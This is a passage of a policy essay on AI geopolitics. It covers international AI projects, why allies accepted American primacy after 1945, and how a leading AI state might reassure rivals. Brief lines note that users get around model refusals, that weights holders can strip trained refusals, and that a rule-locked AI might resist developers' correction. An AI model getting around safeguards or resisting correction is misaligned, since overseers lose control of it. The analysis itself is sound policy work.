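| Site of the computing | 0 | 1 | Neutral hosts are safer for China but weak |
| Chip supply | 1 | 1 | Members can buy chips, but American allies control the supply |
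| Staff | 0 | 1 | American companies do the coalition's work |
| Custody of model weights | 0 | 1 | Someone could still copy a model while it runs |
| Inspection | 1 | 1 | Inspectors would learn where Chinese data centres are |
| Benefits | 1 | 2 | The coalition's founders can withdraw them |
| Transition | 0 | 1 | Both designs start with an American lead |
| Seizure by the host | 0 | 1 | China has no switch in the coalition |
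| Total out of 20 | 4 | 13 | |

The zeros are more informative than the totals. An official might reject the coalition just because its host could seize everything, since good marks for benefits would not make up for that. The joint consortium has no zeros, but it passes only three tests comfortably.

American officials would probably prefer the coalition for many of the same reasons that China would reject it. MacAskill argues that Washington should join because the coalition would let it "entrench its dominance in AI". Under the joint consortium, the United States would have to give up its lead and share its best technology with its main competitor. A more neutral design requires the leader to give up more. Washington might therefore agree to the consortium only if it badly feared losing control of AI or expected China to catch up anyway.

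### Fear of the project itself

Even a perfectly neutral project would concentrate power. If it were the only organisation with superintelligence, every state would be at its mercy, and a coup inside it could be as dangerous as a hostile government. Mearsheimer would expect states to fear such a body for its power alone. Neutrality is supposed to lower q, the chance that the leader uses a decisive advantage against a rival. But a monopoly with very large training runs could raise a, the chance that the leader gets such an advantage. If q fell from 0.4 to 0.25 while a rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk to the rival (a × q) would stay at 20%.

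MacAskill accepts this danger because he thinks a monopoly has a large benefit. An organisation with no competitors could slow down or pause when its AI became hard to control. He also argues that a coalition is less likely to turn authoritarian than a single country, since each member would insist on checks against the others. That is plausible while members need each other, but it is less reassuring to a country outside the coalition, which could suffer from decisions that every member supported.

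Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour international arrangements for halting dangerous AI over a race to build it. They rate the risk of the world being locked into a harmful regime as high if the United States runs a national project and medium if countries coordinate a halt. These ratings come from researchers who already support a halt, but the difference makes sense because an organisation that only inspects and forbids would have no superintelligence for anyone to seize. It would also need fewer of the protections in the table, because it would hold no model weights and have no profits to share.

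Such an organisation would still have to persuade countries to stop, and the benefits of a joint project are one of the few things it could offer them. Smaller powers might be the hardest to persuade. A consortium in which only the United States and China held vetoes might satisfy both of them, but India, which refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, might see it as two rivals sharing a monopoly.

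## Why allies accepted American primacy after 1945

An international project is one way to make a lead tolerable. Another is for the leading state to restrain itself enough that other states choose to live with its power. The United States seems to have managed this with many countries after the Second World War. In 1948 the American diplomat George Kennan estimated that the United States had about half the world's wealth and 6.3% of its population. Yet Western Europe and Japan did not unite against it, and most of their governments became its allies.

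### Ikenberry's bargain

The best-known explanation comes from the political scientist John Ikenberry. In *After Victory* (2000), he argues that the winner of a great war gains a windfall of power and must choose whether to dominate other states, go home, or build an order they will support. Building an order preserves the winner's advantage for longer, because it can set favourable rules while it is strong and won't have to fight for them as its lead shrinks. But weaker states will join only if they expect the leader not to dominate or abandon them. The leader therefore gives up some freedom of action in return for their participation, and shared institutions make it hard for anyone to back out.

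Ikenberry calls this limiting the "returns to power". A party that loses an election can accept the result because the winner can't ban it or cancel the next vote. Similarly, a weaker state can accept losing a trade dispute if the loss does not threaten its independence.

Ikenberry thinks the bargain works best when the gap in power is large and the states are democracies. A leader far ahead can more easily give up short-term gains, and weaker states have more reason to want limits on its power. Democracies also find it harder to reverse their commitments. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, the great powers failed to agree on a general security guarantee, partly because Russia's foreign policy depended on the whims of Tsar Alexander. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was possible in 1919, but that Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power helped prevent it.

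### Limits, access and the cost of leaving

The first big American concession concerned money and trade. In July 1944, 44 countries met at Bretton Woods in New Hampshire and agreed to set up the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, and to fix currencies to the dollar. American officials wanted trade to be as open as possible, while the British and other Europeans feared a depression and wanted room to protect their economies. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) notes that the United States moved a long way towards the European position. The United States still kept much of its control, with about a third of the votes in the IMF.

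The concession may also have been smaller than it looked. In the International Security Podcast's *The Rules-Based International Order* (2026), the historian Marc Trachtenberg points out that the IMF received far too little money to let countries such as Britain run the welfare policies they wanted. John Maynard Keynes, who negotiated for Britain, had asked for perhaps ten times as much and thought the scheme was a failure from the start. Washington also set a hard condition when it lent Britain money in 1946, requiring that holders of pounds be able to exchange them freely for dollars. When Britain complied the following summer, it lost dollars so fast that it had to suspend the exchanges within weeks.

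The Marshall Plan is an example of American restraint. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion and asked the recipients to draw up a joint recovery programme, which gave them some say in how to use the money. It could instead have dealt with each country separately and extracted more from the weakest.

Foreign governments could also try to influence American decisions before they were final, by lobbying Congress, working on a sympathetic department or briefing the newspapers. Ikenberry calls this arrangement a "penetrated hegemony". The separation of powers made it harder for Washington to move suddenly against an ally, and an active press gave foreigners some warning of such moves. But the same system also let Americans block their own government's promises. The Senate kept the United States out of the League of Nations, and in 1950 President Truman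 stopped asking Congress to approve the International Trade Organization, which his own officials had proposed.

Institutions that are hard to leave were supposed to make such promises last. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO), founded in 1949, binds its members more through practical ties than through its treaty. The treaty lets each member decide for itself how to help an ally under attack, and since 1969 any member has been able to withdraw on a year's notice. But American troops stayed in Germany, a joint command planned for war, and West Germany placed its new army inside that command. France could then accept German rearmament just ten years after the war, because West Germany would not control its forces alone and American troops would be there. A member that left would have to replace these arrangements.

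### An empire by invitation

The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad found that West Europeans repeatedly asked for American involvement between 1945 and 1952, and called the result an "empire by invitation". Secretary of State George Marshall announced his plan in June 1947. According to the British diplomat Oliver Franks, British foreign secretary Ernest Bevin realised, before he thought of the money, that the Americans were not going to retreat across the Atlantic as they had after the First World War.

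European governments had good reason to fear abandonment. Trachtenberg says that American policy for most of Truman's presidency and all of Eisenhower's was to withdraw from Europe once the Europeans could defend themselves. Wanting to leave would have made the United States look much less like a conqueror than wanting to stay.

Lundestad's finding fits Britain, France and the smaller democracies better than it fits the defeated countries, West Germany and Japan, which regained their sovereignty on terms that kept American troops on their soil. In the 1950s some people speculated that a Social Democratic government in West Germany might ask the troops there to leave. Ikenberry records an American official's joke that the United States would respond by doubling their number.

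### A common enemy, weakness and distance

Allies may have accepted American power for reasons that had little to do with institutions. The most obvious is that they feared the Soviet Union more, as Walt's balance-of-threat theory would predict. Glaser (2019) thinks this fear explains most of NATO's cohesion. A weak state will join an alliance that exposes it to a stronger partner if the alliance protects it from a greater threat.

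Suppose that in 1949 a West European government sees a 20% chance of Soviet domination if it stays out of NATO and a 2% chance if it joins. Joining also means hosting American troops, which raises the chance of American domination from 2% to 5%. Joining therefore cuts the combined risk of domination from 22% to 7%, so the government should join even if no institution restrains Washington. Without the Soviet threat, joining would raise the risk from 2% to 5%, and the government should stay out.

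America's allies feared Germany as well as the Soviet Union. Glaser points out that Britain and France wanted the United States involved even before they had fully come to fear Moscow, because they did not believe a purely European institution could hold a recovered Germany in check. This complicates Ikenberry's argument, because the governments that knew Germany best doubted that institutional binding would be enough and wanted American power as well.

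Allies also accepted American primacy partly because they were weak, so some of their apparent consent may have been dependence. Germany and Japan were under occupation, and most other allies needed American food, loans and protection. In the 1960s, allies kept holding dollars partly because they feared that a currency collapse would lead the United States to withdraw its troops.

France had more freedom to choose. In 1966 President de Gaulle took it out of NATO's joint command and told American forces to leave the country, which they did. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, Soviet tanks crushed its government within days. Trachtenberg thinks the French withdrawal shows how little NATO mattered as an institution, because French and American commanders soon agreed on how to fight together anyway. But the contrast with Hungary also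 suggests that the two superpowers were different kinds of leader and that their allies could see the difference.

Distance also made American primacy easier to accept. The United States became the largest economy in the world in the late nineteenth century without alarming Europe much, because an ocean lay between them, whereas Germany's rise frightened its neighbours. Ikenberry himself treats distance as one reason for the order's stability. Nuclear weapons also gave Britain, from 1952, and France, from 1960, some protection against conquest by any state.

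In Glaser's own account, the leader's identity can still matter. He thinks West Europeans worried little about American power because they believed American intentions were benign, a belief they based on American democracy and the country's long reluctance to get involved in European security. On that view, allies trusted the United States because of its character, and the institutions added less to that trust than Ikenberry claims.

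### Whether institutions restrain the strong

The political scientist Randall Schweller raises the sharpest doubts about binding. In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, he praises Ikenberry's account of how victors have used restraint but is sceptical that institutions do the restraining. Glaser takes up the argument, noting that a powerful state that breaks an agreement damages its reputation and makes others less willing to cooperate with it later. But when the stakes are high enough, which is when weaker states most need the rules to hold, the powerful state may gain far more by breaking the agreement, and it will usually care less about future costs than about present gains.

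Suppose a leader would lose 20 units of benefit from cooperation if it broke its commitments. It will keep a rule if it would gain only 5 by breaking it, but will break the rule if it would gain 50. With a decisive strategic advantage in AI, the leader would gain more by breaking rules, and it would lose less because it would no longer need its allies' help.

Schweller gives several examples of the United States acting against its allies' wishes. Eisenhower refused to support Britain and France over Suez in 1956, Kennedy adopted a new strategy for defending Europe despite European opposition, and Nixon opened relations with China without consulting Japan. During the Suez crisis, the United States even used the IMF, one of the Bretton Woods institutions, against Britain, holding up money Britain needed until it agreed to withdraw. In 1971, Nixon ended the promise to exchange dollars for gold,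 which the whole currency system depended on, without consulting the other members.

None of these decisions threatened an ally's survival, the danger that weaker states in Ikenberry's account most want to avoid. But they show that the United States could ignore the rules on important matters and still keep its alliances.

American governments often gave way to their allies, but perhaps not because of any institution. In 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson tried to rush West German rearmament. West Germany was still under occupation and had no army, but he failed because the Germans would not go along with it and he wanted a strong Western Europe that would resist the Soviet Union willingly. Trachtenberg compares NATO to the room in which a union and an employer negotiate, where comfortable chairs may help but do not decide the outcome.

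This comparison probably understates NATO's importance. Regular meetings and joint planning let European governments learn what Washington intended and object early. But if Trachtenberg is right that the United States held back mainly because it needed willing allies, its restraint depended on continuing to need them.

### After the Soviet collapse

The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and the alliances lost their main purpose. The 1990s were therefore a fairly good test of whether institutions had made American power much less dangerous to allies. If they had not, allies should have started to leave, according to the calculation in the earlier example.

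The American lead also grew between 1990 and 1998, as the American economy expanded by 26%, Europe's by 17% and Japan's by 7%. NATO and the US-Japan alliance survived and took on new tasks, although the realist Kenneth Waltz expected other states to combine against such a strong power eventually. Ikenberry (1998), in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, attributes the alliances' survival to binding institutions and American restraint.

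Other explanations also fit. William Wohlforth argues that the United States was too far ahead for any coalition to match, so trying would have been pointless. The common enemy had not entirely gone either. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 largely because they still feared Russia. Their applications resemble the invitations that Lundestad found in the 1940s, which also came largely from fear of a neighbour.

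The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 strained the alliances further. France and Germany joined Russia in opposing a United Nations resolution to authorise the war, and Turkey's parliament refused to let about 60,000 American troops attack from Turkish territory. In 2005 the political scientist Robert Pape called this "soft balancing", meaning the use of diplomacy, economic policy and the refusal of bases to frustrate a stronger state without confronting it militarily. He thought other states had long refrained from balancing against the United States because of its reputation for benign intentions, and that its new policy of preventive war was destroying that reputation.

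Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth replied that ordinary politics explained these events better. German chancellor Gerhard Schröder had fought a close election in 2002 before an anti-war public. Turkey's government had asked parliament to admit American troops, and more members voted for the motion than against it, but abstentions left it just short of the required majority. Trachtenberg adds a geographical reason. In the 1960s West Germany was on the front line against the Soviet Union and kept fairly quiet about Vietnam, while France, safely behind it, could protest. By 2003 the front line had moved east to Poland, which backed Washington, and Germany was freer to object.

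Brooks and Wohlforth seem more convincing about motives. France rejoined NATO's joint command in 2009, which would be odd if it had been trying to limit American power in general. But Pape was right that allies can withdraw their help when they think the leader is behaving badly. In 2003, that made the Iraq war more awkward for the United States but didn't stop it.

### American conduct in 2025 and 2026

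Donald Trump's second term has tested the ties between the United States and its allies, this time because the United States has been pulling away. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a security conference in Munich that he worried less about Russia or China than about Europe's retreat from its own values. *The “Rules-Based International Order”* (Trachtenberg 2025) describes the shock across Europe. That April Trump announced tariffs on nearly every trading partner, including allies. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries with more tariffs for opposing his plan to acquire Greenland, then dropped the threat within days.

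Trump has also found many institutions easy to leave. The American withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect in January 2026, a year after he ordered it. That month he signed a single memorandum ordering the United States to leave 66 international organisations, about half of them part of the United Nations.

Access to officials in Washington has not reliably protected allies either. Britain asked for an exemption from the Fable 5 cut-off in June 2026 and did not get one. Talks may have helped end the controls within weeks, but allies had no way to force that outcome.

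American domestic institutions have done somewhat better. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them, though Trump soon imposed others under a different law. In 2023 Congress passed a law that stops a president from leaving NATO without an act of Congress or the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. The law makes formal withdrawal difficult, but it can't make a president defend an ally.

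Opinions differ on how much of the liberal order has been lost. In *Why the Liberal World Order Will Survive* (2018), Ikenberry admitted that the order was in crisis but expected it to last. *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026) argues that the United States can restore it, but finds a growing consensus among Americans that it is dead. The essay also discusses the speech Canadian prime minister Mark Carney gave at Davos in January 2026. Carney called the rules-based order "partially false" because the strongest states had always exempted themselves when it suited them, but he credited American power with keeping sea lanes open and the financial system stable. The Stimson Center's *A Free World That Works* argues that the order defeated the threats it was meant for and has outlived its strategic purpose. If so, the United States has less reason to restrain itself than it had when it was competing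 with Moscow for allies.

The allies have mostly hedged. Nearly all NATO members agreed in June 2025 to raise defence and related spending to 5% of national income by 2035, which pleased Trump but will leave Europe less dependent on him. Canada cut its tariff on a limited number of Chinese electric cars. Japan, Britain and Australia still joined Washington's initiative on AI supply chains. Two years is a short test, but so far the allies' acceptance of American primacy has outlasted much of the American restraint that was supposed to produce it. That suggests dependence and a lack of alternatives explain more of that acceptance than Ikenberry's theory allows.

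### The rival that stayed outside

Whatever persuaded the allies did not persuade the Soviet Union, although the United States invited it into some of the new arrangements. Soviet delegates attended Bretton Woods, but Moscow never joined the IMF. In 1947 the Soviet foreign minister went to Paris to discuss the Marshall Plan but walked out, and Moscow made Poland and Czechoslovakia stay away too. It had already refused the American plan for atomic energy. In each case, joining would have opened the closed Soviet economy or its secret atomic programme to outsiders, in institutions where the United States and its friends had most of the votes.

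NATO was different because its members had formed it against the Soviet Union. Glaser's main objection to Ikenberry's theory is that binding explains how members of an order treat one another but explains little about the states outside it, which are most likely to fight its leader. As NATO tied the United States more firmly to Europe, it also strengthened the coalition facing Moscow.

Trachtenberg thinks a different kind of arrangement stabilised relations with the Soviet Union, namely the tacit understanding the superpowers had reached by 1963 that West Germany would not get nuclear weapons and that American troops would stay in Europe. Moscow could accept this without trusting American institutions, because it got something it badly wanted and could see for itself whether the Germans were building a bomb.

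Ikenberry does claim one success with the Soviet Union, its acceptance in 1990 of a united Germany inside NATO. He argues that Soviet leaders gave way more easily because Western institutions made it less likely that anyone would exploit their weakness. He is probably partly right, since American negotiators argued that a Germany tied to NATO would be safer than one on its own. But the Soviet Union was running out of money and losing control of Eastern Europe, so it had few other options. The institutions may have reassured the Soviet Union when it had nearly stopped competing, but they had not reassured it in the previous forty years.

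China has been a partial member of the American-led order. It joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and grew rich on trade with the United States, but it stayed outside the American alliances in Asia, which increasingly prepared to resist it. Glaser observes that tension between the two countries rose along with their trade.

*After Victory* is about settlements after great wars, but some AI proposals rely on a similar bargain. MacAskill's coalition, in which the United States would keep most votes but give its allies a say, might well satisfy countries that already depend on Washington. The Cold War offers little support for Mueller's hope that the allies' influence could also reassure Beijing. West European governments sometimes moderated American policy, but this did not reassure Moscow, which founded the Warsaw Pact in May 1955, a few days after West Germany joined NATO.

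## How a leading state could reassure its rivals

The institutions that bound the United States to its allies after 1945 did little to reassure the Soviet Union. A leading AI state that wants its rivals to accept its lead would need measures aimed at the rivals themselves. Patell and Guest examine what the United States could do, and much of their advice would also suit China if it took the lead. They use "restraint" to mean a leader's decision not to threaten other countries' survival, even if its AI gives it the power to do so. They present restraint as serving the leader's own interests. A preventive war would do the leader great harm even if it won, so giving up the ability to destroy a rival may be worthwhile if it makes such a war less likely.

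### Why promises lose their force

To reassure rivals, a promise has to keep binding the leader after AI has made it far more powerful. Patell and Guest call the difficulty of doing this the power shift problem. Penalties that look severe now may look small beside what the leader could gain later. For example, a $1 trillion loss equals about 3% of the United States' annual output today, but would equal only 0.3% if AI made its economy ten times larger. The leader's past behaviour also becomes a weaker guide to its future behaviour, since other states could still punish it in the past.

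The leading state's aims can also change, which is the type shift problem. New people take office, and those already there may want more once they can get it. In 2003 Muammar Gaddafi gave up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes in return for better relations with the United States and Britain. Eight years later, under a different American president, both countries joined an air campaign that helped rebels overthrow him. North Korea's government treated this as proof that disarming had left Libya open to attack.

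In a simple model by Patell and Guest, even a small doubt about the leader's promise of restraint can lead a rival to attack. The rival weighs its loss from a preventive war, c, against the chance p that a restrained leader turns aggressive and inflicts a loss of V. It holds back only if p is no greater than c/V. If the rival would lose 20 from war and 100 from domination, it attacks once p is above 20%. If each new government had a 5% chance of turning hostile, five governments would be enough to push p above 20%. The model overstates the case for war because it leaves out the chance that the attack fails to stop the leader.

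### Four kinds of costly signal

A hostile leading state can make the same promises as a peaceful one, so rivals look for actions that a hostile state would find too costly to copy. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of cost, following the political scientist Kai Quek.

A leading state ties its hands when it arranges to suffer a penalty only if it breaks its word. The usual penalty is a damaged reputation, and Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment which found that this risk can make assurances believable. But American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to China, especially if the United States gained from it. Foreign governments could do little to punish a leading state that no longer needed them. Breaking its word would still have some downside, since the leading state might prefer outgrowing other countries to ruling over resentful ones.

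A leader pays sunk costs at once and instalment costs later, whatever it goes on to do. In Quek's example, a country builds a nuclear base abroad to show that it will defend an ally. The construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. Such spending can show that a country is willing to fight, but it is much worse at showing that it is peaceful. A hostile leader gains more than a peaceful one from avoiding a preventive war, because it also gets the chance to dominate, so it will spend at least as much to look harmless.

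A reducible cost is one the leader pays immediately but can recover later. In Quek's example, a country builds bomb shelters, which cost money now but reduce its losses if it goes to war. Patell and Guest reverse the idea by having the leader deposit something valuable that it gets back only if it doesn't attack.

This example uses invented numbers. A rival sees a 30% chance that the leader is an ambitious type, which would gain 100 by exploiting a decisive advantage, and a 70% chance that it is a moderate type, which would gain 30. If the leader loses nothing by exploiting its advantage, both types will exploit it, so the chance of exploitation (q) is 1. Suppose instead that the leader deposits a bond of 40, which it forfeits if it exploits its advantage. The moderate type then holds back, because it would lose 40 to gain 30, but the ambitious type goes ahead because it still gains 60 overall.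 The table compares the bond with other ways of spending the same amount.

| Kind of cost | When the leader pays 40 | Example | Chance of exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Only if it exploits its advantage | Lost reputation and trade | 0.3 |
| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does | Building a joint research centre | 1 |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Running the centre | 1 |
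| Reducible cost | At once, with a refund if it holds back | A bond | 0.3 |

In the base case of the earlier formula, an open cyber campaign was worthwhile for the rival if q was above 0.5, and covert sabotage if q was above 0.2. The bond would therefore prevent the cyber campaign but not the sabotage. A bond of more than 100 would deter both types of leader and reduce q to zero, though the leader might refuse to risk so much.

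Both types of leader would pay the bond to avoid an attack, so rivals cannot tell from the payment which type they face. The bond helps only by changing what the moderate type does later. Similarly, in Patell and Guest's models, a peaceful leader can set itself apart from a hostile one only in special cases, such as when the hostile leader would rather fight early than leave its advantage unused.

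The power shift and the type shift can each stop the bond from reassuring rivals. If AI tripled the gains from exploitation, the moderate type would gain 90, more than the bond of 40 it would lose, so q would return to 1. If the gains stayed the same but an ambitious government had a 30% chance of replacing a moderate one, q would be 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.51, and the open cyber campaign would again be barely worthwhile.

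### Giving up the means to attack

A leader could also make an attack difficult or impossible for itself, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 came fairly close to one. The United States could have outbuilt any other navy, but it scrapped most of the battleships it was building and promised not to build new fortifications on Guam or in the Philippines. Without strong bases there, its fleet would have had great difficulty attacking Japan. Japan could easily check American compliance because battleships take years to build and are hard to hide. The treaty lasted until Japan, which wanted a fleet as large as the American one, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave.

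A leading state could promise to build AI systems that lack dangerous skills, such as designing new weapons, or that have those skills but refuse to use them against other countries. Developers can't yet guarantee either. Dangerous skills may appear as a by-product of general ability, and users often find ways around a model's refusals. An AI that does useful science may also produce inventions that an army can use without further help from AI.

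The guarantee would have to cover later systems too, since an AI that refused to attack other countries might still help build one that would. Patell and Guest suggest an AI that helps develop a successor only if the successor will follow the same rule. They also warn that developers might lose the ability to correct a faulty system, and that someone could use the same method to make bad rules permanent.

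### Checking without giving away secrets

A rival would need to check that the AI systems it knows about obey the limits and that the leader has no secret systems that lack those limits. The first check would have to be repeated, because anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its trained refusals. The second might require the leader to let foreigners track large amounts of computing power throughout its territory.

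A rival could use inspections to learn how to build better AI or where to attack. In the earlier formula, inspections might lower q but raise r, the chance that an attack works. Suppose they reduced q from 0.4 to 0.25 but doubled r from 0.2 to 0.4. With the other base figures unchanged, the expected benefit of sabotage would rise from 4 to 5, even though the rival would trust the leader more.

Nuclear inspectors have tried to solve a similar problem. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency developed instruments that could examine a sealed container of weapons plutonium without revealing a warhead's design. The instruments took detailed measurements but showed the inspector only whether the contents passed the test. The three parties never put the system into regular use. An equivalent for AI might confirm only that a data centre was running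 an approved model, but it could not find a hidden data centre.

Some openness might help even without inspections. In the Perry World House volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's progress. She thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same volume that speed is itself dangerous because it leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. A leading state could be more open without moving faster by regularly reporting its progress. But reports showing that it was about to gain a decisive advantage could provoke the attack it wanted to avoid.

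### Rules for models and officials

Patell and Guest's near-term proposals are easier to carry out. One is to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI should behave. The United States endorsed this principle in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. The government could also require a public process for changing the rule, audit any decision to remove it, and allow only very few people to use a model without it.

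A rule for a commercial chatbot would not restrain a separate military version. American companies also write their own specifications, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic suggests that the government may not want such limits on the models it buys.

Limits built into the chips would be harder to remove. Researchers have proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, which would let chips enforce agreed rules on the AI that runs on them. Their developers said in 2025 that these might take several more years to build. Even then, a chip might not reliably distinguish research on a vaccine from research on a biological weapon.

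Secret military programmes particularly worry rivals, because they would probably contain the most threatening AI-designed weapons. The Pentagon protects its most sensitive work through special access programmes, and the defence secretary can limit reports on some of these to a few senior members of Congress and their staff. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States end these limits on reporting for weapons developed with AI and pledge to use such weapons only in response to aggression. Chinese officials would still see nothing for themselves and would have to trust Congress to object. The new rules might also alert them that such weapons were coming.

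Congress could also make it harder for a president to start a war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president who sends forces into hostilities has to tell Congress within 48 hours and generally stop within 60 days unless Congress approves. Presidents have found ways around these limits. The Obama administration argued that its 2011 air strikes on Libya did not count as "hostilities", and the first Trump administration said that its 2018 strikes on Syria were not a war in the constitutional sense. A 2014 bill to reform these rules covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have covered an attack that AI carried out in an hour.

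A covert attack would be even harder for Congress to prevent. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may limit notice of a covert operation to eight senior members, and sometimes tells nobody until later. Patell and Guest propose stricter deadlines for giving notice and requiring that more people receive it. They accept that each of these reforms would be weak alone, but think several together might be enough.

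They also advise appointing officials with a record of restraint, since the leading state's reputation affects whether rivals believe its promises. Recent American behaviour makes reassurance harder. A Chinese government that feared for its own survival would probably give more weight to the strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader than to a new reporting rule in Washington.

### Escrow, shields and automatic penalties

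Patell and Guest's more speculative measures would require greater sacrifices from the leader. It could place assets in escrow with a third party, which would keep them if the leader attacked. But if the assets were due back on a fixed date, the leader could wait and attack once it had them. Chips might therefore be a better deposit than money, because the leader could leave them abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. The host country could destroy the chips if the leader attacked a rival, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once.

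The value held in escrow would still have to keep up with the leader's growing power. Chips go out of date, and a deposit that is valuable now might be worth little to an economy transformed by AI. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things AI can't make more of, such as prized historical artefacts. Countries outside the agreement could also attack the chips, as Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the Gulf.

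Another proposal is the active shield, a weapon that can fire only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler suggested it in the 1980s. Codes already prevent unauthorised people from firing American nuclear weapons, but they do not stop the government from using the weapons to attack. A missile that disabled itself over a rival's territory would only have to detect its location, but a weapon that had to detect who had started a war would be much easier to fool, and both sides would have reasons to try. Shields would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal, since otherwise the leader could still attack with its other weapons.

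A leader could also arrange to lose something automatically if it attacked. For example, a device could cut the power to American military data centres if it detected an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a partly automatic penalty. If a member reported a serious breach, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China could not veto the sanctions, but they refused to recognise them, and the rule could not force them to comply. Iran was also far weaker than the countries that punished it, whereas an AI leader might be strong enough to disable the device. Patell and Guest consider it very unlikely that the United States would accept such measures today.

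### Sharing the gains

In his Perry World House chapter, Karl Mueller also considers rewards that would make peace more attractive to a rival, such as agreements to share technology. Patell and Guest suggest emphasising uses of AI that benefit everyone, such as eradicating diseases. Shared benefits can raise C, the rival's expected loss from attacking, but they do little to change what a leader would do with a decisive advantage.

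Suppose the leader shares medicines and other AI products worth 10 to the rival, and would stop if it traced an attack to that rival. In the base case, this would raise the cost of an open cyber campaign from 10 to 20, so the campaign would break even only if the rival were certain the leader was hostile. If the leader had a 20% chance of tracing covert sabotage, the cost of sabotage would rise from 2 to 4, and sabotage would be worthwhile only if q were above 0.4. The bond of 40 lowered q to 0.3, so the bond and the shared benefits together would prevent both kinds of attack, which neither could do alone.

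The leader has to choose carefully what it shares. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India used plutonium from that reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Access to a powerful AI model could likewise help a rival build weapons. Sharing the model might reassure the rival by narrowing the gap, but the leader would give up part of its lead. Sharing finished medicines carries less risk for the leader but does less to make the rival feel secure.

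### Relying on resilience instead of trust

Mazarr thinks countries can become safer without trusting each other very much. Under his proposal, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI work, and would cooperate against shared dangers such as terrorists who use AI to make biological weapons. Each would also watch the other's progress, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and protect its AI industry and society against attacks and accidents.

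India and Pakistan distrust each other deeply but have kept a similar promise for decades. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and they have exchanged lists of those facilities every January since 1992. Each can retaliate if the other breaks the agreement. A promise between two countries with comparable AI might last for the same reason, but it would be weaker once one country had a decisive advantage.

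Mazarr doubts that such an advantage will appear suddenly. He expects superintelligence to develop through many small steps and to arrive in some fields much earlier than in others. He also expects discoveries to take years to test and put to use. If he is right, rivals will have time to adapt, and resilience will make each new advance less threatening. He accepts that a sharp threshold could change this, and that leaders might act on a mistaken belief that one was near.

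Frelinger and Mueller's Rideout strategy places less emphasis on promises. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on what stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each superpower came to rely on forces that could survive a first strike, such as missile submarines.

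The Rideout strategy would mainly reassure the country that adopted it. If the United States could withstand a Chinese breakthrough, it would have less reason to attack Chinese laboratories, so Beijing would find it somewhat less threatening. But Beijing would gain more from making itself resilient, because that would lower *a*, the chance that an American lead became decisive. The leader could help by not trying to undermine its rival's defences. It would also have to be careful with its own defences, since Russia's reaction to American missile defence shows that they can look like preparation for an attack.

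Both strategies partly conflict with reassuring rivals through openness. Mazarr recommends concealing and dispersing parts of the American AI industry, which would make sabotage less likely to work but also make American promises harder to check.

### The argument that no promise is enough

Hendrycks and Khoja think no promise would reassure a rival, so they would rely on the threat of sabotage under MAIM. They argue that a bid for total dominance could itself count as an act of war. If a country strengthened its defences and rejected demands for openness and talks, they would take this to confirm that it was hostile. An American government that promised restraint while hiding its data centres could therefore alarm China more than one that promised nothing.

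Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a leader could deliberately build trust. Who is right depends partly on how confident the rival is that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. With the bond in place (q = 0.3) and the other base figures unchanged, covert sabotage is worthwhile for a rival that sees a 90% chance of such an advantage, but not for one that sees a 20% chance. Hendrycks and Khoja are probably right about a rival that sees a runaway lead developing, but Patell and Guest have the better argument in the more uncertain conditions of late 2026, when fairly modest measures might be enough to reassure a rival.

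Promises of restraint also do not reduce the risk that a leading state will lose control of its AI. To reassure its rivals, the state would have to show both that it will restrain itself and that it can keep its AI under control.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed mainly on general principles and ways to communicate. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither had to give up much, since neither was known to want AI to make that decision, and they did not agree on a way to verify the promise.

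Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Their talks on AI guardrails in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, both governments announced an AI incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, but cited analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

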